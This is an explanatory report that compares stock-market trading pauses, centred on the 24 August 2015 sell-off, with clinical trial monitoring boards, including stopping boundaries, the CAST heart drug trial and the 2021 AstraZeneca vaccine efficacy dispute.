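On Monday 24 August 2015 the Shanghai market fell 8.5 percent, and US stock futures dropped to their 5 percent limit before New York opened. The SEC staff study *Equity Market Volatility* found that more than 20 percent of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10 percent below Friday's close in the first 15 minutes of trading. The largest S&P 500 fund opened 5.2 percent down, was 7.8 percent down by 9:35, and was back at its opening price by 9:40.

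The market-wide circuit breaker did not respond because the S&P 500 index fell only 5.2 percent. The study's summary, reprinted as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, explains that the index was based partly on stale prices. The company that calculates it generally used prices from each stock's main exchange. The NYSE opens volatile stocks partly by hand, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. The shares held by the largest S&P 500 fund, valued at live prices, were at one point down 8 percent, so an index based on live prices would probably have crossed the 7 percent threshold. Whether a halt would have helped is uncertain, since prices began recovering within minutes.

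The limit up-limit down system, by contrast, paused trading 1,278 times, compared with 39 on a typical day, as Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) reported for the NYSE in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*. Exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks, accounted for 1,058 of the pauses, spread over 327 products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. About 80 percent of such products had no pauses, but 79 securities had five or more each.

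These funds depend on market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell. Market makers keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares the fund holds by trading the fund against those shares. That morning many of the shares had not started trading or were paused, so market makers could not tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves against losses on it. Wilson and colleagues list other reasons these firms held back, including short-selling restrictions and the risk that exchanges would later cancel their trades.

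Some market makers also feared that a market-wide halt was coming and would leave them with shares they could not sell. This resembles the magnet effect, except that buyers withdrew instead of sellers rushing to sell. In the largest S&P 500 fund, the number of shares offered or sought at the best prices was nearly 80 percent lower than in July.

### How the reopening auctions failed

Most of the affected funds were listed on NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange owned by the same group as the NYSE. Its reopening auctions could move a price only within a limit called a collar, which could be as narrow as 1 percent for securities priced above $50. If buyers and sellers would have agreed only at a price 5 percent away, the auction could not reach that price, and many orders went unfilled. Those orders then moved into ordinary trading, pushed the price to the edge of the new band and set off another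 pause.

The narrow collars also slowed the recovery. More than 60 percent of the day's pauses happened because a price was rising too fast. The bands narrowed at 9:45, after allowing twice the normal movement until then. A market maker described this to the NYSE's researchers as "'elevator down' at the open and 'stairs up' at 9:45". For example, a fund that fell from $100 to $90 soon after the opening and recovered quickly after 9:45 would hit the top of its band at $94.50. If trading resumed near that price after a pause, the next limit would be about $99.20, still below the fund's starting price.

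Other faults added to the delays. When a security had no opening trade, the system used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell as its first reference price, which could be far from any realistic price. Analysis for the exchanges suggested that using the previous day's close instead would eliminate 80 to 90 percent of spurious pauses. Exchanges could also resume trading a few milliseconds before the new price bands arrived, which led to about 4,000 trades outside the bands.

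According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, a brokerage chief executive told an SEC advisory committee that market makers often stayed out of the reopening auctions. Without them, the auctions had fewer buyers and were less likely to produce a lasting price.

The parties disagreed about how to divide the blame. The NYSE's report emphasized the many orders from small investors to sell at any price, often triggered by stop-loss instructions. The fund industry's association, ICI, argued that the price bands had worked and that uncoordinated rules for reopening had caused the trouble. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*, the SEC's staff found that Arca's narrow limits had restricted how fast funds could rebound and may have led to more halts. The NYSE had an interest in stressing investors' orders, since Arca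 belonged to its group, but its report also accepted that the collars needed to change.

### From a clock to a condition

Under the old procedure, a pause could last longer than five minutes if the listing exchange could not reopen the stock, but other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes. One participant told the NYSE's researchers, "What we need is not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt". The participant wanted trading to restart when there were enough buyers and sellers, however long that took.

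The reforms moved in this direction. Within about two weeks, Arca widened its opening collars from 1 percent to 3 percent for securities priced above $50. In 2016 the exchanges began using the previous close as the first reference price when a security has no opening trade. In January 2017 the SEC approved a new reopening procedure that bars other exchanges from resuming trading in a security until its main exchange has done so, Markets Media reported.

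If the orders do not balance after five minutes, the main exchange now extends the pause and widens the collar, then widens it again every five minutes until the auction can set a price. The collar starts from the edge of the band that triggered the pause, according to NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*. After ten minutes, the exchange can reopen as soon as the auction meets the conditions, without waiting for the next five-minute mark. A further change, which the SEC (2017) approved that April, requires the central data processor to publish the auction's reference price and collars so that traders can see the prices at which a security might reopen.

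A longer halt has a drawback, because investors cannot sell a paused fund and related securities become harder to price. Moise and Flaherty cite research by Jiang and colleagues that associated a pause in one stock with higher trading costs in related stocks. On 24 August hundreds of pauses had this effect at once. The new rules allow longer pauses, which are meant to reduce the number of pauses. A supporter of the change told the SEC (2017) that it would make a second halt soon after reopening less likely.

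### What a pause does to prices

Researchers still disagree about whether short pauses calm a market at all. In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) used Nasdaq order records to study the pauses that US exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes over time in affected stocks with changes in similar unaffected stocks, so that whatever influenced both groups cancels out.

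Hautsch and Horvath found that pauses help traders work out a stock's price while trading is stopped. This protects investors from trading at a bad price in the middle of a sudden move. But once trading resumes, prices are more volatile and the stock is harder to trade. The working-paper version reports that pauses tend to break a local price trend, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widens afterwards. Hautsch and Horvath also found that having the rule at all changes how traders behave when they expect a pause, which supports part of the magnet-effect argument.

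The length of a halt may matter. Christie and colleagues, whom Moise and Flaherty also cite, found that volatility and trading costs were higher after Nasdaq halts that lasted five minutes than after halts that lasted until the next morning. A market maker in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* similarly complained that five minutes had been too short for the underlying markets to settle.

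Evidence from Tokyo is more favorable. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) found that pauses in single stocks reduced volatility afterwards and drew in firms willing to buy and sell, most of all in stocks that rarely trade. The benefits were smaller for volatile stocks whose prices had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling too, as the US market was on the morning of 24 August 2015.

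## How a clinical trial's monitoring board decides to stop a trial

Stock prices are public, so a computer can compare them with a threshold every second and halt trading without anyone's judgment. In a clinical trial, almost nobody is allowed to see the evidence that would justify stopping. A typical large trial randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or a control, such as a placebo, and often hides from patients and doctors who is receiving which. The investigators who treat the patients and the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) do not learn how the groups compare until the trial ends.

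The secrecy helps keep doctors and sponsors from biasing the result. Doctors who knew that the treated patients were doing better might enroll different people or care for the two groups differently. A sponsor that saw the interim results could switch the trial's main outcome to one on which its drug looked good.

Somebody has to watch for harm, and much of it shows up only when the treated group is compared with the control group. If an older patient in a trial has a heart attack, the drug may not be the cause, because older people have heart attacks anyway. More heart attacks in the treated group would be a reason to suspect the drug. Doctors can link only a few reactions, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin disease, to a drug from a single case.

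A monitoring board resolves this conflict by having a few outsiders compare the treatment groups. According to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance for sponsors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the board is often the only oversight group that sees both safety and effectiveness results by treatment group. The ethics committees that approve trials generally see only data pooled across the groups.

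### From the Greenberg report to the 2024 draft

Some trials had used monitoring committees since the early 1960s. In 1967 an outside advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out a formal basis for them in recommendations that became known as the Greenberg report. The group reasoned that someone had to review results during a trial to keep patients safe, but that the people who had designed or were running the trial could not be fully objective about the results. It therefore proposed a formal committee with outside experts.

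Government agencies were the first to use monitoring boards, in large trials that aimed to prevent deaths or serious illness. Drug companies followed in the 1990s, as statisticians developed better methods for analyzing a trial before its end. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) gives the agency's advice on when a sponsor needs a board and how the board should work. Since then, boards have spread to smaller trials and more diseases, their charters have grown longer, and some boards now oversee every trial of a product.

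FDA issued the 2024 draft to replace the 2006 guidance, but in late July 2026 it described the draft as neither final nor in effect, and in September it still listed the 2006 version as final. The delay is not unusual, since FDA took more than four years to finish the 2006 guidance after announcing its draft (FDA 2001). According to RAPS, a society for specialists in medical regulation, a trade association for medical device makers complained that the 2024 draft seems mainly about drugs and overlooks trials without a control group.

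Neither document is binding. FDA's regulations require a board only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, although the agency strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness. NIH is stricter about the research it supports and requires boards for multi-site trials that could put participants at risk, according to a policy of its nursing research institute (NINR).

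On 2 November 2026, NIH published its own draft monitoring policy, which would replace one from 1998. According to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, NIH would require a monitoring plan for all the clinical research it supports, almost two-thirds of which is not clinical trials, and would match the amount of oversight to a study's risks.

### Who sits on a board

The sponsor or the trial's steering committee normally chooses the board's members. Most are doctors who specialize in the disease or people who know how to run trials, and at least one should be a biostatistician. The FDA suggests considering a medical ethicist for trials with unusually high risks, and it especially wants the chair to have served on a monitoring board before.

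Board members are paid for their work, but they should have no other continuing financial relationship with a commercial sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. FDA also warns against intellectual conflicts of interest. A researcher known for strong views about the treatment may be unable to judge the results fairly. The sponsor screens candidates for both kinds of conflict and should ask whether they already serve on boards for competing products.

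A sponsor therefore picks the people who will judge its trial and usually pays them. Its influence is limited because the members have other careers, the rules for their work are set before there are any results, and the FDA can ask to see the records afterwards. The sponsor also benefits from a board it cannot influence, because regulators and doctors have more reason to believe the result.

Barring anyone with past industry ties from the board could exclude the best candidates, because the researchers who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that develop treatments for it. FDA therefore lets informed insiders speak to the board under tight limits on which sessions they attend and what data they see.

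### Charters and closed sessions

Every board should work under a written charter that specifies what questions the board will consider, what it may recommend, when it will meet, what data it will receive and how many members must be present. All members should agree to the charter before the first interim analysis (a look at the results before the trial is finished), and ideally before the first patient enrolls. A board that wrote its rules after seeing data could shape them to fit. For the same reason, a board that has seen the treatment groups' results compared should not redesign the trial.

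A board meeting usually has two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can discuss recruitment, dropout rates and late paperwork with the board, and tell it about relevant outside research. Only board members and the statistician who prepared the analysis attend the closed session, where they compare the groups. The written report to the board also has an open and a closed part, and the board keeps separate minutes for each session.

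The statistician who prepares the comparison for the closed session is usually not a board member. This person is independent, preferably from outside both the sponsor and the board, and should take no part in decisions about changing the trial, though the board's own biostatistician does vote. FDA acknowledges that an outsider may know the trial less well and so miss what matters in the data.

A comparison of the groups is unsafe to share even if they are labeled only A and B. If 30 patients have died in group A and 12 in group B, a reader who knows something about the drug can guess which group received it. FDA therefore treats coded comparisons as unblinded, meaning that they reveal which group is doing better.

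A separate committee often decides whether an event counts, for instance whether a patient's chest pain was a heart attack. Its members must not know which treatment the patient received. The monitoring board knows this or could work it out, so it should not make these decisions. Separating the two roles keeps knowledge of the treatments from influencing the evidence the board evaluates.

### Why looking often produces false positives

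Each time a board checks a trial's results, it has another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. The standard test divides the difference between the groups by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. In a trial with one final analysis, researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors in either direction. A treatment that does nothing will pass that test about 5 percent of the time, appearing beneficial in half of those cases and harmful in the other half.

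If the board applies the same test at the 5 percent level at five evenly spaced looks and stops the first time the result passes, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14 percent. This is lower than the 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵) chance of at least one false positive in five separate trials, because each look includes the data from the earlier ones.

A stopping boundary corrects for this by requiring more evidence at each look. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same higher threshold every time. With five looks, a threshold of 2.41 standard errors brings the overall chance of a false positive back to 5 percent. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls. At look *k* of five, their threshold is 2.04 × √(5/*k*), which gives 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04.

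Suppose that 20 percent of untreated patients die and a new drug reduces this to 15 percent, saving 5 patients in every 100. A trial with 1,800 patients, half of them on the drug, has about an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference with a single test at the end. The table gives the approximate difference in deaths per 100 patients that would cross each boundary.

| Look | Patients so far | Pocock threshold | Difference needed | O'Brien-Fleming threshold | Difference needed |
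|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 2.41 | 9.6 | 4.56 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 720 | 2.41 | 6.8 | 3.23 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 1,080 | 2.41 | 5.6 | 2.63 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 1,440 | 2.41 | 4.8 | 2.28 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2.41 | 4.3 | 2.04 | 3.6 |

Under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, a first look would stop the trial only if the drug seemed to prevent nearly every death, so a stop that early is very rare. But a trial of a drug that saves 5 patients in 100 would cross the boundary by the fourth look more than half the time. The final test is almost as easy to pass as it would have been without interim looks. Pocock's boundary makes stops at the first two looks more likely but makes the final test harder to pass. A trial that finished with a difference of 4 deaths per 100 would succeed under O'Brien-Fleming and fail under Pocock.

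Both boundaries require the number and spacing of the looks to be fixed beforehand, but boards meet when members are available, and patients enroll at unpredictable rates. Alpha spending, a method Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, removes this restriction. Alpha is the accepted chance of a false positive, usually 5 percent. The trial's planners choose a rule in advance for how much alpha the board may use by any stage.

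Under the simplest rule, spending is proportional to the data collected. A board that meets when 20 percent of the data is in may use 1 of the 5 percentage points, which sets the first threshold at 2.58 standard errors. If it next meets at 30 percent, it may use another half a point, and the statistician calculates a new threshold from that. The board may add or move a meeting, but not because of what the results show.

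### Stopping for harm and stopping for futility

Boards usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. A monitoring plan might require a difference of 4.56 standard errors at the first look to stop for benefit but only 1.96 to stop for harm. Under that plan, the board in the trial above could stop if the drug seemed to cause about 8 extra deaths per 100 patients, but not if it seemed to prevent 15.

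A low threshold for stopping a trial for harm produces more false alarms. With a threshold of 1.96 at each of five looks, the board would stop about 7 percent of trials of a treatment that had no effect. These false alarms are often acceptable, because patients lose little when a trial of a useless drug ends early but may die if a trial of a harmful one continues. As with any halt, a fairly small probability of harm justifies stopping if the harm would be large enough.

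If a drug appears to be saving lives but may also cause a side effect, FDA accepts that the board may want to measure the side effect more precisely before acting. FDA therefore recommends that boards see effectiveness results even when their main job is safety, because a board that saw only the side effects could end a trial of a drug whose benefits outweighed them.

Boards can also look for harms that the planners suspected beforehand. In a large trial of hormone replacement therapy, the organizers made specific plans to detect a rise in breast cancer. For harms nobody expected, the board compares all serious medical events in the two groups. More comparisons again mean more chances of a misleading difference.

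A trial can also stop for futility, when it has little chance of showing a benefit even if it continues to the end. Suppose the 1,800-patient trial is half finished and both groups have had the same death rate. The trial still has about a 21 percent chance of ending with a significant benefit if the drug saves 5 patients in 100, but only about a 0.3 percent chance if the drug does nothing. The board must decide how much it still believes the original estimate, and it cannot settle that from the halfway data alone.

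Stopping for futility spares patients an ineffective treatment and frees money for other research. The risk is a false negative, in which the board abandons a treatment that works. Stock exchange rules have no equivalent, since they respond only to danger.

### Where the boundary stops and judgment starts

When a result first crosses a boundary, the board learns that chance is an unlikely explanation for one outcome. It also has to consider whether the benefit will last, whether important subgroups of patients share it, and whether the trial has collected enough information about side effects. A drug that reduces deaths in the first six months may do nothing by the third year, and nobody may ever find out if the board ends the comparison at six months and the control patients start taking the drug.

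Boards can ask for analyses outside the original plan and consider research from elsewhere. The FDA treats the statistical stopping boundary as a guide for the board and expects it to recommend an early stop for benefit only when the data are compelling. There is no formula for weighing a clear reduction in heart attacks against a small, uncertain rise in strokes.

The board's freedom to use judgment has limits too. If the results of a related trial suggest that the current trial should change, FDA wants the sponsor or steering committee to propose the change. They have not seen the interim comparison between treatment groups, so nobody can accuse them of choosing a change that helps the drug look better. The board has seen it and could face that accusation even if it acted in good faith, as could a sponsor that had looked at the interim results.

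Boards seldom stop trials. They most often recommend continuing as planned, and FDA suggests that the written report can be a single sentence to that effect. Short of stopping the trial, a board can recommend lowering the dose, excluding the patients at highest risk, or warning participants about a new danger and asking for their consent again. It can also recommend suspending enrollment or treatment until it has resolved some uncertainty, rather than for a fixed period.

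If patients enroll within weeks and doctors follow them only briefly, a trial may be over before its monitoring board has met. For such trials, FDA suggests building in pauses before each dose increase or appointing a single independent monitor who can act quickly.

### Why early winners look too good

A trial that stops early for benefit tends to overstate the benefit, because it stops when the results look unusually good. In the example, the drug truly prevents 5 deaths per 100 patients. At the first look, a board using Pocock's boundary can stop only if the observed difference is at least 9.6 deaths per 100, so every trial that stops there overstates the real effect by a factor of at least 1.9.

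About 12 percent of such trials would stop at the first look, and those trials would report an average benefit of almost 12 deaths prevented per 100, more than double the true benefit. The statisticians would have made no mistake, and the boundary would have correctly shown that the drug works, but the trials would overstate its effect. FDA's draft, citing a 1989 paper by Pocock and Michael Hughes, makes the related point that estimates early in a trial are unstable, and that there is a substantial chance that one of several interim looks at an ineffective product will show an apparently significant benefit.

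The exaggeration is smaller when a trial stops later. At the third look, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires a difference of only 6.1, close to the true difference of 5. This is one reason to prefer a boundary that makes the earliest stops very difficult. Overstatement can hurt later patients, since doctors may accept serious side effects for a benefit that is half as large as they think. A board deciding whether to stop for benefit must weigh the interests of these patients against those of the control group, who could start a better treatment at once if the trial stopped.

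### The sponsor decides

The sponsor makes the final decision and may reject the board's recommendation to stop, although doing so leaves a written record that FDA can request after the trial. A board that recommends a change should give the sponsor only the data needed for a reasonable decision. If the sponsor learned the full comparison between treatment groups and then chose to continue, it could no longer run the trial without bias.

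The sponsor is also legally required to tell FDA promptly if it ends a trial over safety, and to investigate whether a board's safety finding must be reported to the agency and to the other investigators. FDA can also order a clinical hold, which delays or suspends a trial. But most of the time, a board has power because a sponsor that overruled its own independent experts would have to explain itself to regulators, and to patients' lawyers if the drug turned out to be dangerous.

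A trial stop covers much less than a market-wide trading halt. A competitor testing a similar drug can continue unless its own board or the FDA finds a reason to intervene.

### Watching trials in real time

Monitoring boards meet at intervals, but FDA is now testing a system in which its own scientists see signals from a trial as they arise. On 28 April 2026 FDA announced two early-stage trials of this kind. One is AstraZeneca's test of a drug combination for mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and the other is Amgen's trial for small cell lung cancer. The agency agreed with each company beforehand on the criteria for reporting a signal. By the announcement, it had received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial, while Amgen was still choosing its last sites.

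The technology comes from Paradigm Health. In the lymphoma trial, its software takes data directly from patients' electronic health records and other sources (HealthDay, 2026). The FDA will receive high-level signals about safety and effectiveness but will not collect all the data on individual patients, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026).

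The main aim of the FDA's plan to track clinical trials in real time is speed, and earlier warning of harm is a second benefit. The agency hopes to shorten or remove the gaps between phases of testing, when companies compile results and wait for permission to proceed, and its leaders presented the plan as a way to keep up with China, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, complained that key signals can take years to reach the agency.

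FDA planned to follow with a larger pilot and choose its participants in August 2026. Companies could use AI in the pilot to flag safety problems and select doses, according to TechTarget's *FDA moves toward real-time review of clinical trial data*. RAPS reported in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* that drug companies and academics had asked the agency to clarify the pilot's purpose and set up a governance structure with specific goals and metrics.

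Continuous data allows more frequent testing, and repeated tests raise the chance of a false positive. Ten evenly spaced tests at 1.96 standard errors raise it to about 19 percent, and testing forever would eventually produce a significant difference even if none existed. Criteria fixed in advance can control this risk, as alpha spending does for an ordinary monitoring board, but only if officials do not act on every fluctuation between the agreed signals.

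Real-time reporting also lets the regulator see data while a trial is running. FDA's draft would restrict comparisons of effectiveness during a trial to the board and its statisticians. Early-stage cancer trials often have no control group, so there may be little comparative data to keep confidential. But the commissioner's stated goal was to extend real-time review to all phases, including the large randomized trials in which monitoring boards do most of their work. In those trials, a regulator who saw the comparison as it developed would know results that the sponsor must not know, while still meeting the sponsor to discuss changes to the trial.

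## Two boards at work: the CAST heart trial and the AstraZeneca vaccine dispute

In April 1989 the monitoring board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) recommended withdrawing two heart drugs from the trial because they appeared to be killing patients. Doctors across the United States were already prescribing both. In March 2021 the board monitoring a trial of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine objected to how the company had described the results to the public, but it did not want to stop the trial.

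### Why doctors trusted the heart drugs

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats, and those who have more of them are about four times as likely to die. By the 1980s two drugs, encainide and flecainide, could suppress the extra beats very effectively, and the FDA had approved both for serious rhythm disorders. Doctors assumed that removing the warning sign would also remove the danger, and began prescribing the drugs more widely. Earlier trials had not shown that such drugs prevented deaths, according to DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. (David DeMets is one of the two statisticians who introduced alpha spending.)

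Marketing reinforced the habit. In an editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the Cleveland Clinic cardiologist Maloney (1989) complained that advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk that the drugs themselves could cause dangerous heart rhythms.

### A trial designed to find a benefit

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, sponsored CAST to find out whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. The trial tested encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, which the FDA had not yet approved. Patients first tried one or more of the drugs, and those whose extra beats fell by at least 80 percent entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to either the drug that had worked for them or an identical-looking placebo. The investigators planned to enroll 4,400 patients, enough for a 90 percent chance of detecting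 a 30 percent reduction in sudden deaths.

The original CAST plan tested only for a benefit. The board met in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled, and raised the evidence required to declare a benefit to the usual 1.96 standard errors, before any adjustment for interim looks. It also added a boundary for harm that mirrored the one for benefit. Members did not expect to need the harm boundary, and they called it advisory so it would not bind them.

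### What the board saw

In January 1988, before any results were available, the members decided to review the data under coded labels to stay objective. They could ask for the codes at any time.

In the first results, which came in September 1988, 3 of 576 patients on "Drug X" had died suddenly, compared with 19 of 571 on "Drug Y". With the groups labeled this way, the board members could not tell whether the drugs prevented most sudden deaths or caused them. The 22 deaths were about 5 percent of the number the planners expected by the end of the trial, which was meant to study long-term use. The board made no recommendation, left the codes sealed and planned to meet again in six months.

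"Drug Y" was the real medicine. DeMets and Friedman found in retrospect that the September figures had already crossed the harm boundary. A rough test for two groups of about equal size is to divide the difference in deaths by the square root of total deaths, which here gives 3.4 standard errors. But some clinics had been slow to report deaths. If every death that had occurred by then had been counted, the figures would have been 22 against 10, or about 2.1 standard errors, which is below the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence would have weakened as the late reports arrived, even though the drugs really were dangerous.

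The next warning came in late January 1989, when the trial's coordinating center, which summarized the data every month, told the institute that the gap had widened. Institute staff saw the results by treatment on 13 February. The board members did not see them until a conference call on 2 March, when they learned which group was which. The FDA now advises that the board should see such results first. The members asked the staff to verify the treatment codes and search every clinic for unreported deaths. The trial continued during these checks until the board's regular meeting on 16 and 17 April.

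The checks confirmed the trend, and the results for all three drugs combined had crossed the harm boundary. Encainide and flecainide accounted for the excess. CAST's *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among 730 patients on those two drugs (7.7 percent) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0 percent), over an average of ten months. There was about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. Fatal and nonfatal cardiac arrests caused by abnormal rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The board recommended dropping both drugs when only about 15 percent of the expected events had occurred.

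Fewer patients had taken moricizine, and the early results slightly favored it, so the board let that part of the trial continue in a new form. In the original trial, every patient took a drug during the introductory period. Deaths in that period seemed high, but there was no placebo group to compare them with. In the new version, half of the patients took a placebo for the first two weeks.

In April 1991 the board, again working from coded data, saw 12 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other during those two weeks. This time it unmasked the data immediately and learned that the 12 had been on moricizine. The deaths had not crossed the harm boundary, so the board waited three months. By July the count was 15 to 3 and the chance that the main trial would show a benefit had dropped below 10 percent, so the board recommended stopping.

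### What made the decision possible

Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people were taking encainide or flecainide when the trial's results came out. Sudden death is common enough after a heart attack that detecting the extra deaths among people taking the drugs required a randomized control group. A pilot study of about 500 patients had raised no safety concerns, but it also lacked a placebo group during the introductory period.

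The trial also counted deaths. The drugs were effective at reducing extra heartbeats, the measure doctors had been watching, and CAST admitted only patients in whom they worked. If the trial had measured only extra beats, both drugs would have appeared successful. Someone had to judge whether an abnormal rhythm had caused each death, but the total number of deaths required no such judgment and showed the same harm.

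Because the board had set its harm boundary in advance, its members did not have to decide how much evidence was enough while looking at a result that contradicted what most cardiologists believed. They still used judgment in applying it, separating moricizine from the other two drugs even though the boundary covered all three. DeMets and Friedman also describe a pressure to wait, because doctors might have gone on prescribing the drugs if the board had stopped the trial before the evidence was convincing. But every extra week put the trial's own patients at risk.

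Far more people took encainide and flecainide outside the trial than in it. The institute told the investigators the day after it heard from the board, alerted drug regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden, and then went to the press. The New York Times ran the story on its front page on 26 April. Many doctors were furious because worried patients were calling and the doctors knew only what the newspapers had printed. The scientific report did not appear until August. According to Maloney, officials said that informing doctors first would have taken several months and might have cost lives.

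Wiki Journal Club records that encainide and moricizine later left the market. According to the review *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, flecainide is still used for carefully selected patients, mostly those with other kinds of rhythm disorder.

### The 79 percent announcement

In CAST the board and its sponsor agreed about what the data showed, but in the 2021 AstraZeneca dispute the sponsor had already given the public its own account of the data. AstraZeneca had tested the vaccine it developed with the University of Oxford in a trial of 32,449 people in the United States, Chile and Peru, with two people receiving the vaccine for each one who received a placebo. The company led the trial, but NIH had appointed the 11 members of the monitoring board, who oversaw all the major Covid-19 vaccine trials that the federal government supported.

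The dispute concerned efficacy, the percentage by which vaccination reduces the rate of illness compared with a placebo. *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a Washington Post report carried by The Nation Thailand, reconstructs the weeks before the dispute. The board first saw data up to 17 February, which showed an efficacy of 79 percent. It considered the figure "unstable" because many possible cases still awaited review. At a later meeting, data up to 16 March showed 75 percent. The board cleared the data for release to the company but strongly recommended that it first resolve 33 possible or probable cases, which could lower the figure to 69 percent.

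On Monday 22 March AstraZeneca announced an efficacy of 79 percent, based on data up to 17 February. NIH published a favorable news release the same day, *Investigational AstraZeneca vaccine prevents COVID-19* (2021). That evening the board wrote to the company, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID, part of NIH), and the federal agency that had helped fund the trial. The board wrote that the company had chosen the figure that was "the most favorable for the study" over the most recent and complete one.

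Within hours, early on 23 March, NIAID announced that the board was concerned that AstraZeneca might have used "outdated information" and so given an incomplete view of the vaccine's efficacy. Gale (2021) reported that the agency did not elaborate. The board's efficacy figures became public when newspapers obtained the letter. Kahn (2021), in *AstraZeneca’s U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap*, gave the board's range as 69 to 74 percent, and the Post gave it as 69 to 75 percent.

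AstraZeneca replied that the trial's rules had fixed the 17 February cut-off in advance. This is a reasonable partial defense, because setting the date beforehand keeps a company from choosing the one with the most flattering results. But the company's team had also looked at the later cases, and its announcement did not mention that the efficacy figure might change.

The company's executives thought they had been open. Bloomberg Businessweek, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that the board had approved the interim analysis the Friday before and advised the company to make sure the unverified cases would not change the result much. On Sunday the company took Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, and other officials through those cases and told them that the efficacy figure might drop by a couple of points. Nobody objected, but no board member was on the call. The accounts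 conflict on when the board told the company how far efficacy might fall. According to the Post, the board had urged the company to resolve the 33 cases because efficacy might fall to 69 percent. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the board did not share its lower range with the company until after the announcement.

### How 79 became 76

The company's staff reviewed 49 more cases in two days, a job that normally takes weeks, and published the new result on 25 March.

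| Source of the figure | Efficacy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Company's announcement, 22 March | 79% | 141 cases up to 17 February |
| Board's letter, 22 March | 69% to 74% (or 75%) | Later data, with some cases unresolved |
| Company's update, 25 March | 76% | 190 cases, with 14 more unresolved |
| Journal article, September 2021 | 74% | Published trial report, as summarized by Medznat |

The published totals show roughly why the efficacy figure fell. The trial had two vaccinated people for every one on placebo, so 79 percent efficacy among 141 cases implies about 42 cases in the vaccine group and 99 in the placebo group. At 76 percent and 190 cases, the split is about 62 to 128. The 49 added cases therefore included about 20 vaccinated people and 29 on placebo, an efficacy of only about 65 percent.

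The drop from 79 to 76 percent could easily be chance, because by a standard approximation 141 cases only place the efficacy between about 70 and 85 percent. The vaccine also still appeared completely effective against severe illness. The board's complaint is stronger as an objection to selective reporting, since the company knew of newer data and left it out. The final figure of 74 percent was lower than both of the company's figures and at the upper end of the board's range.

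### What a board can do when it disagrees

A monitoring board has few formal powers over what a sponsor says. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* leaves responsibility for reporting a trial with the investigators and the sponsor. *The Essential Role of Data and Safety Monitoring Boards*, an article on the Covid-19 vaccine trials, urges sponsors to be ready to act on a board's recommendations or to resolve reasonable disagreements through a robust process.

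The AstraZeneca board advised in private and then objected in writing, as boards ordinarily do. Unusually, its letter also went to NIAID, a government agency that had helped to run the trial and was free to speak publicly. NIAID then made the dispute public. In an ordinary commercial trial, the board advises only the company that appointed it. Such a board could object to a misleading press release, and its members could resign, but it would have no obvious way to correct the public record without breaking confidentiality.

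DeMets, who had served on monitoring boards for nearly half a century, told the Post that it would be "very uncommon" for a board to challenge a news release, because sponsors seldom contradict the board's reading of the results. Stephen Evans, a professor of pharmacoepidemiology in London, said that boards and investigators sometimes disagree but usually settle it in private, and called this public dispute unprecedented.

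### Whether NIAID should have gone public

Peter English, a former chair of the British Medical Association's public health medicine committee, called the statement "grossly irresponsible". He argued that it would make people think something was badly wrong with the data and would damage confidence in vaccines generally. AstraZeneca's executives objected that nobody had contacted them before the letter arrived. On 31 March Fauci told reporters, "I didn't question their data at all," which is hard to reconcile with the tone of his agency's statement a week earlier.

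Fauci argued that the agency could not ignore the letter once it had read it, and that silence could have looked like a cover-up, according to Salon's *Did AstraZeneca fudge vaccine efficacy data?* (2021). NIH had also issued its own release on the favorable results that morning, so staying quiet would have left that release uncorrected. There were earlier reasons to doubt the company's openness. In November 2020 it had led with an efficacy of 70 percent, an average of 62 percent in one group and 90 percent in a smaller group given a different dose. It had also failed to announce a pause in its trials that September.

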